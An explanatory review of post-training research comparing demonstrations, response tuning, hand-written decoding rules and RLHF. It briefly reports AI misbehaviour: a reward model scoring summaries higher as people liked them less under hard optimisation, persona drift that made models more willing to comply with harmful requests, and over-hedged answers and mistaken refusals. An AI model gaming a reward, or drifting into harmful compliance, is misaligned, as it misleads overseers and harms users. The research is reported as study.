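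The model did poorly on second turns partly because the examples were all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The LIMA team saw a similar improvement when they added thirty conversations to their data, but here the prompted model still scored well below the tuned model's 7.73.

First-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, even when there was room for more than 200. The team then fine-tuned the same base models on examples from the same dataset. With Mistral-7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better at 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. In the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better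 for both models.

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from how Lin's team selected tokens rather than from the examples. They always chose the most likely token and used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. The base model's answers got much worse under some other settings, while the tuned model did well under all of them. Fine-tuning had made good answers more dependable, even where the base model could already produce them.

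### Training on answers without questions

URIAL's prompt still shows the model which answer belongs to which question. Hewitt and colleagues asked whether a model needs to learn this at all. In what they called response tuning, they fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses but replaced every instruction with an empty string. The loss for each example was

$$-\log P(\text{response} \mid \text{empty string})$$

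where ordinary SFT would have had the instruction in place of the empty string. Training could therefore teach the model what answers look like, but gave it no direct information about how an answer depends on the request.

They then gave the model ordinary instructions and compared its answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on the full LIMA examples. The win rate was 43.3% for response-tuned Llama-2-7B and 43.7% for response-tuned OLMo-7B, compared with 2.4% for the untuned Llama model. The result shows that most of the improvement from LIMA's data remains without the instructions. It does not show that response tuning makes a strong assistant, because the opponent was only a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples.

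The team checked two ways information about instructions could have entered the training. The chat template labels the turns "user" and "assistant", and a base model might already know what these words imply. Replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered the win rate only slightly, to 41.8%. Some responses also begin by restating the question. The team used GPT-4 to find and rewrite these, which made up 99 of the 1,030 examples. OLMo-7B's win rate fell only from 43.7% to 43.3%.

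An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently found much the same thing with four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters judged at most 6% of the untuned models' answers acceptable. That share rose to between 81% and 97% after training on responses alone, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 86% to 99% after ordinary SFT. Training on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly tone also produced a model that answered a wide range of instructions appropriately.

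Leaving out the instructions did make the model worse at meeting specific requirements. On a test that counts how many separate requirements an answer meets, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% after response tuning and 77% after SFT. For example, when asked to put keywords after each question and separate them with semicolons, the response-tuned model put them before the question and used commas. Training on requests paired with answers apparently helps a model follow such details, which matter in a useful assistant.

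The same pattern appears in prompts. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL and left only the answers, Mistral-7B v0.2 still scored 6.94, compared with 6.99 for the full prompt. But when they paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, well below the 6.52 the model scored with no examples. A base model doesn't need examples to show it how answers match questions, but it will copy a mismatch if the examples contain one.

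### Can a base model recognise the right answer?

If training on responses is enough, the base model must already connect requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by taking random pairs of examples from the Alpaca dataset. For each pair, they checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{other response} \mid \text{instruction})$$

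Fine-tuning on LIMA did not improve this ability in either model. Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

The test is easier than it may seem, because most random responses are about something else and a model can pass by picking the relevant one, whether or not it can recognise a correct answer. A long text also usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so a long correct response can score below a short irrelevant one, which may help explain why the scores are not higher. The result supports the claim that base models can match a request to the right kind of answer, but does not show that they can distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

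### Training on poems, recipes and chess

Response tuning still teaches a model what good answers look like. To see whether even this was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single narrow task. They used 374 requests for short Python programs, 1,000 school mathematics problems, 571 poems requested by title, 1,000 recipes requested by name, or 1,000 chess games requested by the players' ratings. They then tested the models on general instructions as before:

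| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still answered many unrelated requests in prose. When asked how American states got their names, the model trained on recipes gave a sensible list, though it opened with a hyphen as if listing ingredients. The model trained on mathematics often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did to mark their final results. Its answers looked more like mathematics solutions when the request resembled a mathematics problem.

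The chess models were the exception, answering almost everything with a list of moves. The team suspected this was partly because opening moves are so predictable that a model can learn to give them nearly all the probability, whatever the request.

Narrow training got the models to answer, but their win rates of about 23% were far below the 43% from response tuning, which teaches models what a good answer looks like.

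### Three rules written by hand

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues dispensed with training and examples, and adjusted the base model's probabilities directly. At each position, their program gave every token $w$ a score $r$ that depended on the text so far, $x$, and combined it with the base model's probability:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of zero leaves a token's relative probability unchanged, and each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7.

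One rule makes the model more likely to stop as the answer gets longer. The score for the end token rises steadily from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the end token's relative probability by about 400. Another rule gives fixed scores to 15 tokens. It penalises "I", "We" and "should", for example, because the base model used them in mistaken refusals. It slightly favours exclamation marks and the symbols for headings and lists. The remaining rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token the model has already used, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth.

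With these rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as after training on poems or mathematics. Without the stopping rule, the win rate fell to 10.4%, without the repetition rule to 14.3%, and without the 15 fixed scores to 16.3%.

None of the rules refers to the content of the request, so the base model must have supplied the connection between request and answer. Human judgement did help, because the team adjusted the rules by hand using a separate set of 56 instructions. The answers were also often poor. The team displayed three that it had not picked for quality, and considered only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good.

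The rules also help explain the high score that Zhao's team found for a base model without examples. A surprising share of the difference between a useless continuation and a passable answer comes from stopping the model from repeating itself. So win rates like the 2.4% that Hewitt's team measured without a repetition penalty partly reflect a fault in how base models generate text, and may exaggerate how much the models lack.

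### Why so little might be enough

Together, these experiments suggest that a base model already gives a suitable answer more probability than an unsuitable one, but gives most of its probability to text that is not an answer. A change that makes answers in general more likely can then be enough to produce suitable ones, because the base model's existing probabilities determine which answer it gives.

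Suppose someone asks a base model for a tiramisu recipe. In this made-up example, the model gives a total probability of 0.1% to good tiramisu recipes, 0.001% to good answers to other requests, and nearly all the rest to other text, such as further requests. Training then multiplies the probability of everything that looks like an assistant's answer by 10,000, regardless of the request. After rescaling to a total of 100%, good tiramisu recipes have about 90%, answers to other requests 1%, and everything else 9%. The model now usually gives a good recipe, even though training never linked the word "tiramisu" to one.

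Training on poems presumably works by making unwanted continuations less likely, since it doesn't directly raise the probability of recipes. When the request is clearly not for a poem, an ordinary answer is then the most likely continuation left. The hand-written rules also work mostly by suppression. Hewitt and colleagues see these rules as evidence that the change from base model to assistant can be very simple. Later researchers made this idea more precise by measuring the length of the program needed for the change.

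This mechanism explains how a base model can answer at all, but it explains less well what separates an excellent answer from a passable one. If the base model gives a plausible wrong proof a higher probability than a correct one, favouring answers in general cannot make the correct proof the more likely of the two. The response-ranking test did not include such cases.

### Assistant-like text in pretraining

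A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the base models may already have trained on conversations with assistants. Many developers now mix demonstrations into pretraining, which in effect begins SFT, so little more is needed to complete it. Few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders usually can't check. This could also explain the result for Mistral-7B v0.2 without examples.

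Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B as a check on this, and it gave similar results to Llama-2-7B in most of their experiments. An and colleagues also repeated their main test on OLMo-7B. They argued that their other base models could not have trained on much text in the chat template they used, because those models so rarely answered properly before tuning. This argument applies only to that template, and a model may have trained on many questions and answers in other formats.

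OLMo's training data had no deliberate additions, but even ordinary web text contains a great deal of question answering, such as the Stack Exchange pages in LLaMA's training data. This is consistent with the view that next-token training is enough, since on that view a base model learns to answer from such pages. Copies of chatbot conversations on the web are a more serious problem for the view, because they can pass on the effects of the comparisons and rewards used to train those chatbots.

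A model trained on no modern text would avoid this problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples modelled on LIMA. Every response drew on a document from the period and used only words from that document, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the instructions, and people checked them for knowledge from after 1913.

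Luo and colleagues report that their instruction-tuned models performed about as well as other historical models whose tuning had relied on modern language models. This suggests that a small set of demonstrations can work without chatbot text in pretraining. But matching other historical models is a low standard for an assistant. The base model answered 43% of questions correctly on an easy science test, while a smaller modern base model answered 77%. Old books also contain many questions and answers, including catechisms, which teach religious doctrine in that form.

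### The Assistant Axis

All of these experiments judge a model by its output. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the assistant in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They asked tuned models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They also recorded the average activations while the models behaved normally. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the normal average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

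To test whether this direction had any meaning before post-training, they took it from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it, at various strengths, to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and strength.

As the researchers strengthened the adjustment, the base models more often described helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The characters also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Lu and colleagues concluded that the tuned assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters the base model had already learned, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

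They also found that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in base and tuned versions of Gemma. But they measured the base model's activations on text that the tuned model had written, so this comparison has the same weakness as Lin's. The steering experiment is better evidence because the base model wrote its own text. It shows that pretraining supplies a helpful sort of character, but it did not test whether the adjusted base models could answer questions well, which is much harder than completing a sentence about one's job.

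Post-training doesn't firmly fix this character. Three tuned models stayed close to their usual position on the axis in simulated conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from that position when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. In a separate test, models far from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to comply with harmful requests.

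## The case that an assistant must learn from judged answers

The experiments on base models largely explain how a model comes to answer at all, but they show less about what makes one answer better than another. The case for training on judged answers starts with that second question. Its supporters usually accept that demonstrations are a good way to begin. They object that the next-token loss rewards a model for matching a text, whether or not the text is good, and doesn't assess the answers the model would write itself.

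### What imitation leaves out

Before ChatGPT existed, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) gave three reasons why maximum likelihood is a poor target for a model meant to write well.

One problem, already seen in the example about France, is that the loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as a made-up fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym.

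Another argument is that next-token training teaches a model to copy weak demonstrators as faithfully as strong ones. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if one demonstrator in ten gives a certain wrong answer to a question, a perfect imitator will give that answer a tenth of the time.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has a different optimum. Stiennon's team trained their model, $\pi$, to maximise the expected value of

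$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. The probabilities that maximise this are

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z$ again making them add up to 1. Hewitt's team adjusted a base model with a formula of the same form, but their scores came from three handwritten rules, whereas these come from people's verdicts on whole answers. If the right answer scores two points more than the wrong one and $\beta$ is 1, the odds in its favour rise from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, and the wrong answer's share falls from 10% to 1.5%. (Real training only approximates this optimum, and the reward model may have the scores wrong.)

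The remaining reason is that during SFT the model predicts each token from words that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. After one mistake, that text is unlike what it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. Jiang and colleagues point out that imitation learning in robotics and games has the same weakness, known as compounding errors.

Jiang and colleagues also show how little SFT tells a model about its own answers. They rewrite the SFT update as a reinforcement learning update, in which the model samples an answer $y$ and receives the reward

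$$\frac{\mathbb{I}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $y^*$ is the demonstrated answer and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Every other answer earns nothing. An excellent paraphrase of the demonstration and a dangerous falsehood get the same zero.

Judged answers also have a practical advantage, because people can often judge work they could not have produced. Many readers can pick the better of two sonnets without being able to write either. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to be most useful where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time to produce.

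### The first large test: summaries of Reddit posts

The team tested the argument on Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Filtering left 123,169 posts, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The team fine-tuned models similar to GPT-3 on these summaries with the next-token loss. Paid workers then compared pairs of summaries, mostly written by models, and the team trained reward models on about 65,000 of these comparisons. It then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned models.

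"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the post's author had written. For a supervised model with 13 billion parameters, the figure was 43%. For models trained on human feedback, it was 61% with 1.3 billion parameters and about 70% with 6.7 billion.

A model that imitated the human writers perfectly would be preferred to them 50% of the time on average. The supervised model was approaching that mark from below, while the feedback models had passed it. But Reddit users summarising their own problems are not a demanding standard. Better demonstrations would have given the supervised models a higher target, and the later LIMA results suggest that choosing them carefully could have helped a good deal.

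The advantage carried over to news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise. Workers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart. A model fine-tuned on news summaries averaged slightly higher, at 5.40.

One of the less famous results bears more directly on the loss. The team checked whether a summary's log-probability under a supervised model could predict which of two summaries a worker would prefer. Guessing would be right half the time:

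| Model that wrote both summaries | Another worker | Reward model | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.3% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.3% | 47.3% |

Log-probability helped somewhat in telling good summaries from bad ones when the weakest model wrote them, but not when the strongest model did. The reward model agreed with workers about as often as workers agreed with each other. The comparison is slightly unfair to log-probability, because total probability tends to be higher for short texts. The longer summary had the higher total probability in only 26% to 30% of pairs, while workers slightly favoured longer summaries. The next-token loss, which averages over tokens, might have done better.

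The reward model also had faults. When the team optimized hard against an earlier version by weakening the penalty for drift, its scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell. Eventually, it gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. A model that learns to judge answers from a limited set of comparisons is reliable only for answers similar to those in the set.

The study's most serious gap is that it didn't test feedback against high-quality demonstrations that took as many hours to write. Collecting the training comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that matching those hours would have made the test fair, but they considered it too expensive. So the experiment showed that feedback could beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries was a better use of those hours than writing them.

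### InstructGPT and its supervised twin

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 and ranked the model's own answers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

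The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. For each ranking prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

This time InstructGPT could be compared with a supervised model of the same size, trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model's 73.4% of the time, to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt of examples 71% of the time. They preferred GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data to the supervised model only 29.8% of the time, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data only 26.8% of the time, though each was trained on roughly a million examples. The right kind of demonstrations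 therefore mattered a lot, and rankings improved the model further.

To test whether InstructGPT had simply learned the tastes of the people who then graded it, its developers also had it graded by contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred it at about the same rate as the original graders did.

The comparison also used a well-tuned supervised model. The team trained it for 16 epochs, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one, because longer training kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They also used the reward model to choose which saved copy to keep, so the "SFT-only" model had already benefited from human comparisons, if only in that final choice. The LIMA team later reported the same pattern of output quality improving while held-out loss rose.

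The supervised model did come out ahead on one measure, producing the least toxic continuations in a test with prompts likely to provoke offensive text. But contractors also liked its continuations least and thought they followed poorly from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was writing very short or degenerate text.

Reinforcement learning also had a cost. It made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team's remedy was to add the next-token loss back in. The full objective for InstructGPT was to maximise

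$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(\text{pretraining text})\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. This repaired most of the damage and barely changed how much people liked the answers. Simply raising $\beta$, to keep the model closer to its starting point, did not work as well. The best-known early success of RLHF therefore relied on next-token training in all its stages, including the last.

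Training on the rankings gave InstructGPT the contractors' habits as well as their judgement. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the many factors involved. The team thought this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

### Wider reach, less variety

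InstructGPT's contractors judged its answers to prompts much like those it had trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied how each stage affects a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs and the variety of its answers. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but reduced the variety of the answers.

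The loss of diversity is unsurprising given the two objectives. Next-token loss heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to any answer in the data, so the model has to cover them all. Training on judged answers maximises the expected score, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, and only the penalty for drift limits this. This pressure removes the careless tenth of answers, but it also removes good answers that score slightly below the top one.

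Whether this loss of variety matters depends on the request. Someone who wants a fact needs only one good answer, but variety helps with brainstorming and open-ended writing, which made up 11% and 46% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's token predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

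### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied what training data a developer with a limited budget should buy, which neither OpenAI study shows. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and made demonstrations all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of that total. The rest were preference pairs, which they used for DPO after SFT.

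The experiments included more than a thousand training runs, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on one task at a time: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, or solving school mathematics problems. For summarising and helpfulness, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with reference answers. IFEval tested instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of problems with known answers, tested mathematics.

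With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best, which fits LIMA's result well. With more examples, the best mixtures usually contained more preference pairs than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations. The pattern was similar when another preference method, KTO, replaced DPO.

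Leaving out demonstrations altogether made results worse, especially in mathematics. With 10,000 training examples in total, using even a tenth or less of them as demonstrations before DPO improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The team read 50 answers from each kind of model to find out why. The base model often gave a bare answer with no working, even when told to reason step by step in a set format. DPO alone produced somewhat more reasoning but did not teach the format. Its loss discourages large departures from the starting model, and a worked solution was a large departure. Training on a few demonstrations first brought the model closer to writing worked solutions, so that DPO could then improve them.

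Raghavendra summarizes this research as showing that a little SFT gives a model the habit of reasoning in steps, and that preference tuning then makes the reasoning more accurate. The mathematics results support the first claim better than the second, since even the best mixture of the two did only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Counting a preference pair and a demonstration as one example each is also an imperfect comparison. A pair contains two answers and a verdict, while a demonstration contains only one answer, so a budget with more pairs usually has more text to learn from. Either kind of example may cost more. Using GPT-4o, the team paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. For human work, they cite roughly equal estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. After some initial SFT, preference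 data remained the better purchase at most of the prices they simulated, but not when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

### An agent trained in stages

These experiments concern single answers, but developers now also train agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as search engines. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, search, online retail and instruction following. They trained one model on all four in sequence and a separate expert on each.

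The team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model for mathematics and instruction following. Search and retail require tool calls in an exact format, which the base model had not learned, so for those tasks the team first used rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on filtered examples of successful tool use, and then applied reinforcement learning. When they skipped the fine-tuning for search, the share of valid tool calls fell as training went on, and more of the model's attempts hit the length limit.

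They concluded that SFT establishes valid behaviour and that reinforcement learning brings the main gains in ability. The clearest support comes from the two tasks without SFT, where reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 6.5% to 25.8% and the IFEval score from 46.0 to 86.2. For search and retail, the main results give scores after both stages, so they don't show how much of the gain came from each.

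Another of the team's experiments complicates the conclusion. They had the four experts attempt their training tasks, kept the successful attempts, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set with the ordinary next-token loss:

| Test | Base model | Expert trained on that task | Expert's training | One model fine-tuned on all four experts' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 6.5 | 25.8 | RL | 20.0 |
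| Search (Natural Questions) | 13.3 | 49.9 | SFT, then RL | 48.0 |
| Retail tasks | 3.5 | 33.2 | SFT, then RL | 10.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 46.0 | 86.2 | RL | 57.3 |

Plain imitation of the experts recovered what rewards had taught them in search, and much of it in mathematics, but far less in retail and instruction following. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because one model had to learn all four tasks while each expert specialised in one. The case for judged answers remains largely intact, since rewards had trained the experts and the team had filtered their attempts for success. But the result counts against the stronger claim that a model can only acquire such skills from rewards directly.

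Wang and colleagues also argue that SFT overwrites a model more than reinforcement learning does. SFT typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much. They took the model that had been through all four stages and fine-tuned it on the experts' attempts. Its score on complex searches rose from 25.0 to 38.0, but its IFEval score fell from 84.8 to 53.6. Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's other abilities. The expert they trained for instruction following using only reinforcement learning scored zero on AIME, where the base model had scored 6.5.

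All these results come from one small base model, but the division of labour matches current practice. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applied work from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing preference for pipelines that combine SFT and reinforcement learning.

### More data, more computing power and longer answers

Sceptics can reasonably object to most of these results because the later stages of training usually get more data and computing power than SFT. A better final model therefore doesn't necessarily show that models learn better from judgements than from demonstrations.

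This objection applies to InstructGPT. Its rankings covered two and a half times as many prompts as its demonstrations, with several answers to each. Training the supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), and training InstructGPT took 60. Both figures are tiny beside the 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, but part of the 73.4% win rate may reflect the extra data and computing. Li's team later showed with Humpback that adding good demonstrations continues to help well beyond 13,000.

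Raghavendra and colleagues provide the best answer among these studies, because they held the number of examples fixed and preference pairs still gave better results at larger budgets. But they compared different data as well as different losses. Isolating the effect of the loss requires experiments that train on the same answers with different losses.

The other common objection, that judges reward length and style, also applies here. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their feedback model and their supervised model, each with 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, they found that people still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the summaries people had written of their own posts about 65% of the time. The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening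 it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

A judge's taste cannot explain higher scores on tests that a program marks, such as AIME. But these scores can rise because a model has become good at the particular things the program checks. *ACLArena* reports that its instruction-following expert gained 40 points on IFEval, which it classes as similar to the expert's training. On IFBench, which has less familiar constraints, the expert gained about 15 points, from 14.4 to 29.0. It had evidently learned something general, though much less than IFEval alone would suggest.

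None of this evidence shows that reinforcement learning in particular is what matters. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N with a supervised model, without training that model further. At the same average reward, people judged its summaries to be about as good as those from reinforcement learning.

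## The case that the loss suffices if the data carry the feedback

Stiennon's team found that, for summaries, choosing the best of several answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning. If that holds more generally, a developer could train a model on the chosen answers with the ordinary next-token loss. This suggests a middle position, in which a good assistant may need judgement somewhere in its training, but people or programs can supply it by choosing, labelling or writing the text, without changing the loss.

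### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model $\pi$ answers a prompt $x$, and a program gives each answer $y$ a reward $R$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is then the probability of a right answer:

$$J = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient of $J$. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

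$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Researchers call this a policy gradient, "policy" being their word for the model that acts. To estimate it, a developer samples $N$ answers from the model and averages $R\,\nabla \log \pi$ over them. Wrong answers have a reward of 0 and drop out. If $N_+$ answers are right, the next-token loss on those answers alone is

$$L_{\text{kept}} = -\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{right answers}} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

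and comparing the two expressions gives

$$\nabla J \approx -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}$$

A small step that lowers the loss on the right answers is therefore also a step that raises the expected reward. Only the size of the step differs, by a factor equal to the success rate. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove this for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. (The loss here adds up the terms for each answer's tokens. Averaging over each answer's length would give extra weight to tokens in short answers, and the match would no longer be exact.)

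SFT on other people's demonstrations has only the artificial exact-match reward that Jiang and colleagues described. *GFT* (2026) calls this reward sparse. With filtered samples, the reward comes from a real test of the answer, so any right answer earns it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to one prompt with probability 0.6 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. A thousand samples will contain about 600 wrong answers, which a filter removes, and about 300 and 100 of the two right ones. A model refitted perfectly to the remaining 400 matches their frequencies, giving the right answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to 100%.

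In general, perfect refitting gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)}{P(\text{right} \mid x)}$$

This has the same form as the optimum for RLHF, with $R$ in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. The filter keeps both right answers at the same rate, so the first remains three times as likely as the second.

*RL's Razor* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 amounts to alternating between filtering the model's samples and moving the model towards the filtered set.

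The methods can differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that if a developer samples until every prompt has the same number of right answers, training maximises the logarithm of the probability of being right instead of the probability itself. The gradient of the logarithm is the original gradient divided by that probability. This multiplies the weight that REINFORCE gives a prompt by 10 if the model solves it 10% of the time, and by 2 if the model solves it 50% of the time. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, approximately maximises another increasing function of the same probability. A flexible enough model would reach the same optimum with any of these objectives, putting all its probability on right answers, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of the rescaled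 versions.

### Where the equivalence stops

The proof covers one step, on samples from the current model. That step changes the model, so the samples become slightly out of date. Reinforcement learning can correct for this with importance weights. Each sample's contribution is multiplied by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, so an answer that has become twice as likely counts twice as much.

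Plain next-token loss leaves these weights out. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, shows that it still improves a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof uses the fact that any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. With $u$ as the importance weight, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\,R\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[R \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

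The left side is the expected reward, and the right side is what SFT on the old model's filtered answers maximises. The two sides are equal when the models are identical, and the gap grows as the new model changes. If an answer has become four times as likely, the bound replaces that factor of 4 with about 2.4. Training for a long time on one filtered set therefore approximates reinforcement learning less closely than training on newly sampled answers.

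Filtering also discards the wrong answers, which lose probability only because the right ones gain it. GRPO instead weights each answer by its reward minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training directly lowers the probability of the wrong answers. This can be risky, because an answer's log-probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the negative examples avoids this kind of failure and makes training stable.

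Repeated rounds of sampling and training can make a model's answers less varied. In the worked example, a batch of four samples would miss the rarer right answer about 66% of the time. If a developer trains on batches this small and then samples again, one right answer will tend to replace the other.

More rounds also can't help with a problem the model never solves, because the filtered set then contains no correct answers to it. Davis and Recht point out that more sophisticated policy gradient methods have the same limit. Either the base model must sometimes solve the problem, or someone else must supply correct answers.

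### Rejection sampling and its repeated forms

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference tuning. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Llama 2 Chat all used it.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed an influential early version for reasoning in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason through a question before answering. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, then trained on that reasoning as if it had been given no hint. This partly makes up for the lack of training signal from problems the model can't solve on its own.

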